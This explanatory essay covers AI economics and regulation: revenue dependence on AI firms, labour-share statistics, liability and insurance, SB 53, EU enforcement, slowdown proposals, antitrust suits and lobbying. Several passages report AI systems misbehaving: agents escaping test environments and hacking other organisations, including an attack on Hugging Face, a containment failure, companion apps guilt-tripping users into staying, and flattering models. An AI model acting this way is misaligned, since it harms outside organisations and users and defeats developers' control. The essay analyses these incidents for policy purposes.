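Suppose two states each raise $100 billion a year. The first gets $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from four equally large AI companies. The second gets $20 billion from taxes on wages and $80 billion from four such companies. Both states spend $50 billion a year on services for citizens. In both, the AI companies can keep operating during a strike.

| Event | Revenue lost by the state that relies on wages | Revenue lost by the state that relies on AI companies |
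|---|---|---|
| Half of all workers strike for three months | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| A tenth of the population leaves for good | $8 billion a year | $2 billion a year |
| One of the four AI companies leaves | $5 billion a year | $20 billion a year |

If a tenth of the population leaves, each state also saves $5 billion a year on services. The first state is still $3 billion worse off, but the second is $3 billion better off. Similarly, if an extra $3 billion a year for education raised wages by 5%, the first state would collect another $4 billion in tax and the second only $1 billion. A finance minister who looked only at the budget would approve the spending in the first state and refuse it in the second.

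The second state would have to worry much more about keeping its AI companies happy. Its citizens would have to rely on elections, courts or officials' consciences, because the government would lose little if they went on strike or left.

A country that imports its AI could lose its wage taxes without gaining much revenue from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which much of the lasting profit from AI goes abroad as licence fees, which ordinary company taxes largely miss. The government of such a country might want to support people who had lost their jobs but be unable to afford it.

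### Do votes, laws and shares depend on work?

People don't lose their rights when they stop being useful to an employer. Retired people, for example, still vote, own property and win cases in court. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues more generally that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that if wages vanish, income from AI will go to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people, and doubts that all of humanity would lose it. Assuming that researchers solve technical alignment, he guesses that humanity as a whole losing power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Carvalho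 (2025), an economist at Oxford, also explores how AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very severe outcome.

Davidson's objection is a good reply to the claim that everybody loses power, but it hardly applies to people who own almost nothing. A household with $20,000 in shares and a 5% return gets $1,000 a year. If its shares became ten times as valuable, it would still get only $10,000, far less than most full-time wages in a rich country. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and people who live entirely on investments can't earn back what they lose, as a worker can. Even owning a great deal doesn't guarantee lasting influence. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs.

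Pensioners' rights may be safe partly because the state still depends on younger workers, who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well those rights would hold up in a country where almost no one worked.

AI could also strengthen citizens' position. An honest AI adviser could read a 900-page bill for every voter and explain who would gain from it. Davidson thinks leaders with truthful advisers would foresee losing control and cooperate to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Such AIs would help most if ordinary people had advisers about as good as those of companies and governments.

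*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or lease out. If millions of people refused to lease their shares, they could slow the economy much as a strike does. But a government might be able to override the keys or change the law behind them, whereas it can't easily force millions of people to work well. The proposal therefore works best if citizens get the keys while they still have other ways to defend their right to them.

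### Would people resist in time?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating people almost as onlookers. The feedback loops it describes nearly all make matters worse, although history suggests that people push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the shock to vary by country. The European Union's labour protections, for instance, may soften it.

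Politicians can act before mass unemployment occurs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, separates policies that compensate people for lost work from those, such as training, that prepare them for change. But training helps less if AI can soon do the jobs people train for.

The screenwriters could strike effectively because the studios needed their scripts. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Both examples suggest that workers should use their leverage while employers still depend on them. Davidson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. He thinks it makes sense to put off most of the work on the danger, because it would develop gradually and people will understand it much better later. Waiting would be sensible if the danger left people's power intact, but this one may reduce their ability to respond before they agree that it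 is serious.

### What the 2026 figures show

How much time there is depends on how fast AI spreads through the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to spread slowly, a view they call "AI as Normal Technology". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the spread of those products. A model may pass a law exam years before law firms reorganise around it. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

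Großmann agrees that people and institutions will shape AI's effects, but replies that institutions change in response to new incentives. A benefits office might introduce AI under close supervision, then dismiss most of the people supervising it after two good years. Even if the change were slow, it could be hard to undo.

American workers are getting a smaller share of what businesses produce. Popular Information reports that pay and benefits made up 52.8% of it in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Official statistics on FRED's *Business Sector* (2026) page show that the share fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that workers' bargaining position has weakened markedly since the pandemic, when employers were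 competing for staff.

AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Labour's share had already lost about ten of the eleven percentage points by the third quarter of 2025, when it stood at 53.8%, according to Fortune (2026), and the decline was under way two decades before ChatGPT. GDN Online points to weaker unions and globalisation. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* also blames corporate tax cuts and policies hostile to unions. AI could still explain part of the recent drop, but very high profits at a few chipmakers would lower labour's share even if AI had replaced no workers.

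Pay can rise even when labour's share falls. Output per hour in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. If output per hour rises that much while labour's share falls from 53.8% to 52.8%, real pay per hour still rises by about 1%. The United States lost 92,000 jobs in February, but unemployment was only 4.4%, so human work still seems to be needed.

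So far, the figures fit the view of AI as a normal technology better than they fit mass replacement, though they also show that workers were losing ground before AI could do much of their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology view holds unless there is a sudden break, for example if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He isn't very worried about that. But developers already use AI to help build its successors, and if that speeds up progress enough, years of slow change in the labour market will be a poor guide to what comes next.

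## Which rules would bring private and public interests closer?

A rule works best when it targets the particular reason safety doesn't pay. In the earlier calculation, L was the firm's own loss from an accident and P was a safety measure's other effect on the firm's profit. The table lists five kinds of rule and the gaps they could close.

| Rule | Gap | Effect on the developer's calculation |
|---|---|---|
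| Liability | Accidents hurt people who never dealt with the developer | Adds their losses to L |
| Compulsory insurance | A small firm can't pay for the damage it might cause | Replaces a loss it could escape with a yearly premium |
| Disclosure and outside audits | Buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one | Lets a careful developer earn a higher P |
| Testing and release controls | Customers and courts react only after the harm | Makes revenue depend on taking precautions |
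| Shared speed limits | A developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals | Removes most of that loss from P |

### Making developers pay for harm

Suppose a coding agent leaks the records of a million people who never used it, and each of them loses $100. If the developer is liable, it owes $100 million. It should then be willing to spend up to $1 million a year to reduce the annual chance of such a leak by one percentage point, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so.

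Liability fails when the harm exceeds what the firm is worth, because the firm cannot pay for all of it. In the example of the $5 billion safety programme, a firm worth $1 trillion could cause a $10 trillion disaster. Liability would also fail after an extinction, because there would be no court to enforce it.

Compulsory insurance helps with accidents of intermediate size. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. On average, its owners would lose $20 million a year and everyone else would lose $180 million. If the law made the start-up buy $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $200 million a year, and halving the risk would save the company $100 million a year. American nuclear operators already have to carry insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, so each has reason to care about the others' safety.

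Insurers will cover one company for at most about $20 billion, and many are excluding AI altogether. A law that required more coverage than anyone sells would in effect ban the AI product.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award extra damages when a small accident showed that a much larger one had been possible. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might qualify as such an accident.

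Suppose the carelessness that could cause the $10 trillion disaster also causes, on average, 1,000 minor accidents for every disaster. The firm could pay only $1 trillion after a disaster, leaving $9 trillion uncovered, or $9 billion for each minor accident. If courts added $9 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the safety programme would become worth buying. Lowering the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would also prevent one minor accident on average. The firm would save $9 billion in extra damages and $1 billion of its own expected loss from a disaster, for a total of $10 billion, which equals society's expected gain.

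Nobody knows how many minor accidents happen for every disaster, though. If there were only 100, the right sum would be $90 billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so legislators might have to use fines instead. And a company facing a $9 billion bill for a minor accident would have a strong reason to hide it.

### Asking a court to stop development

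On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. They asked for an order instead of money. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI systems direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

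The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
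- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger a community's health or interfere with its property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work. They need to show a loss of this kind because the law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in 2023.

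Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This is a good argument for an injunction rather than damages, since an injunction works even if the defendant could never pay. But executives' warnings don't prove that a particular practice is illegal, and a judge would have to decide how dangerous models are before anyone has built them. If the companies lose the case because of these warnings, other executives will learn to keep quiet about risks.

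No court had ruled on the suit by 13 November. Florida's Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar new OpenAI models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after that filing. The pause also followed a containment failure at OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed.

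### Letting outsiders see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, but must still publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

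The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with a $5 billion safety programme, so the law puts pressure on developers mainly through publicity. A bank can compare two developers' reports and choose the developer with better protection against hackers. But the bank in the earlier example stood to gain only $1,000 by favouring a developer that worked harder to prevent catastrophe, and a published report doesn't change that. On catastrophic risk, legislators, courts and journalists are more useful readers than banks.

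SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the public mostly has to take a developer's word. Amodei wants a federal law that would require every frontier developer to embed outside evaluators, as Anthropic has agreed to do. The evaluators would check whether each developer's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Lifland supports this and Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license.

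Evaluators have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. An AI law could let a public agency assign the evaluators and charge developers a fee.

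Vague disclosure rules achieve less. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't say how detailed the summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. The AI company xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that the state would be taking its trade secrets. It is also challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*. The Knight Institute supports the California law in its own *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that transparency lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. If so, transparency serves public understanding as well as safety.

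### Making sales depend on safety

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

The power to restrict sales may matter more than the fine. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If a fifth of that revenue came from Europe, losing the market for six months would cost the company $6.7 billion. That would be enough to make the $5 billion programme worthwhile if the company was certain to be caught.

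It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers what happens before a model is released. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research and development covers such testing. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, which may settle the question.

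The gap is serious because a model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. The government could block either step through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects its judgements to be contested under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

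### A speed limit for everyone

A developer that delays a release alone loses more money than one that delays along with its rivals. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $1 billion in late sales and $4 billion in sales to customers who leave for a competitor. If every developer has to wait, most of the $4 billion loss is avoided.

Amodei proposes that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that covered only big improvements would tempt companies to advance in many small steps.

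The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block each dangerous model until its protections improve. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge correctly how safe a model is, but it would also slow harmless research.

Companies can't easily create such limits themselves, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,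 replied that there was no need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say these statements show that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

The subscribers argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less to 20 million people for six months, the loss would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. The threat of such damages discourages companies from slowing down together, even if none of them ever has to pay.

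AI companies that cooperate on safety may not be able to use safety as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thinks this ruling may stop courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Most of the experts in the report opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies, but many wanted competition agencies to say in advance which joint safety work they would accept. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. For example, sharing a way to detect deceptive models should be easier to defend than agreeing on a release date.

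Officials distrust the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant one (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

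A legal limit on the speed of AI development avoids most of these problems, because companies that obey a statute haven't made a deal with each other. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or to any company slowing down on its own. The subscribers and the nonprofits appear to want opposite things from the same companies, but neither group's case rules out Congress imposing a slowdown.

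### Protecting choices and beliefs

Most of these rules target accidents and catastrophes, so a companion app could pass every test for biological and cyber risks and still make users feel guilty about leaving.

The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An extra minute and a half of chat, the effect De Freitas and colleagues measured, probably wouldn't count. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to say that a chatbot isn't human if users might think otherwise, to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, so the law leaves intact most of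 the incentive to hold users' attention.

A ban on emotionally pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, with the same $1,000 penalty, would do more. In the earlier example, ten extra minutes of attention earned an advertising-funded company 20 cents. A 1 in 5,000 chance of paying $1,000 would cancel that gain. Regulators could check compliance cheaply by sending each app a few hundred goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did. American companies would probably challenge the ban as a limit on free speech.

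Flattery is harder to ban because regulators can't easily distinguish it from tact. They could instead require developers to publish how often their models side with a user who is clearly in the wrong, which Cheng and colleagues measured using Reddit posts. Customers might not care about the results, but developers would find it harder to say that nobody had tested for the problem.

A rule on advertising could require companies to keep adverts separate from answers and to give auditors the data for the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier. A company that promised independent answers but secretly sold influence over them could already face a claim under consumer protection law.

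None of this stops a government from using AI to watch its citizens. That requires a law that limits officials as well as companies.

### Who pays to influence the rules

AI companies and their backers have spent heavily on the politics of regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

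Money went to both sides. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded the largest network, Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money wasn't used for elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature.

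After Bores lost in June, Leading the Future spent much less freely. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Voters' hostility may therefore limit what the money can buy, at least in public.

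Lobbying attracts less attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The head of one safety group told POGO that all the money was against regulation, but this overlooks Public First, whose money supports it. Even a company that lobbies for regulation can try to shape it in its own favour.

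One objection, known as capture, is that large companies will write rules only they can afford to follow. Revenue thresholds like the one in SB 53 address part of this objection by giving small developers lighter duties, but those lighter duties also apply to a small developer with a dangerous model. Another test of a proposal is how much it would burden the company that makes it. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, an antitrust exemption with no binding limit would not burden its supporters and could let them restrict competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) therefore has some reason to call the request for such an exemption "a ruse".

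### Lost ground, lost time and weak enforcement

The objection that regulation would let China catch up is strong against a long slowdown by one country alone, but weak against the rules that legislators are most likely to pass soon. A ban on companion apps that guilt-trip users gives a Chinese laboratory no advantage. A 90-day wait gives it a small one, but the United States would stay ahead if its lead is longer than the delay. The much longer slowdown that Lifland favours would need an agreement with China.

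Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose better AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, and a rule postpones it by three months. About 25,000 people would die who might have lived. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the rule would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 320,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the comparison shows only that a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a short delay. Amodei's waiting period would do less harm than a general pause, because doctors and biologists could use a new model while its developer waited to use it for AI research.

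Weak enforcement could undermine all of these rules. If skipping a precaution saves $5 billion and the chance of being caught is 10%, skipping it is profitable unless the penalty exceeds $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion. But if evaluators inside the company raised the chance of being caught to 90%, a penalty of about $5.6 billion would be enough. Losing the European market for six months would cost more than that.
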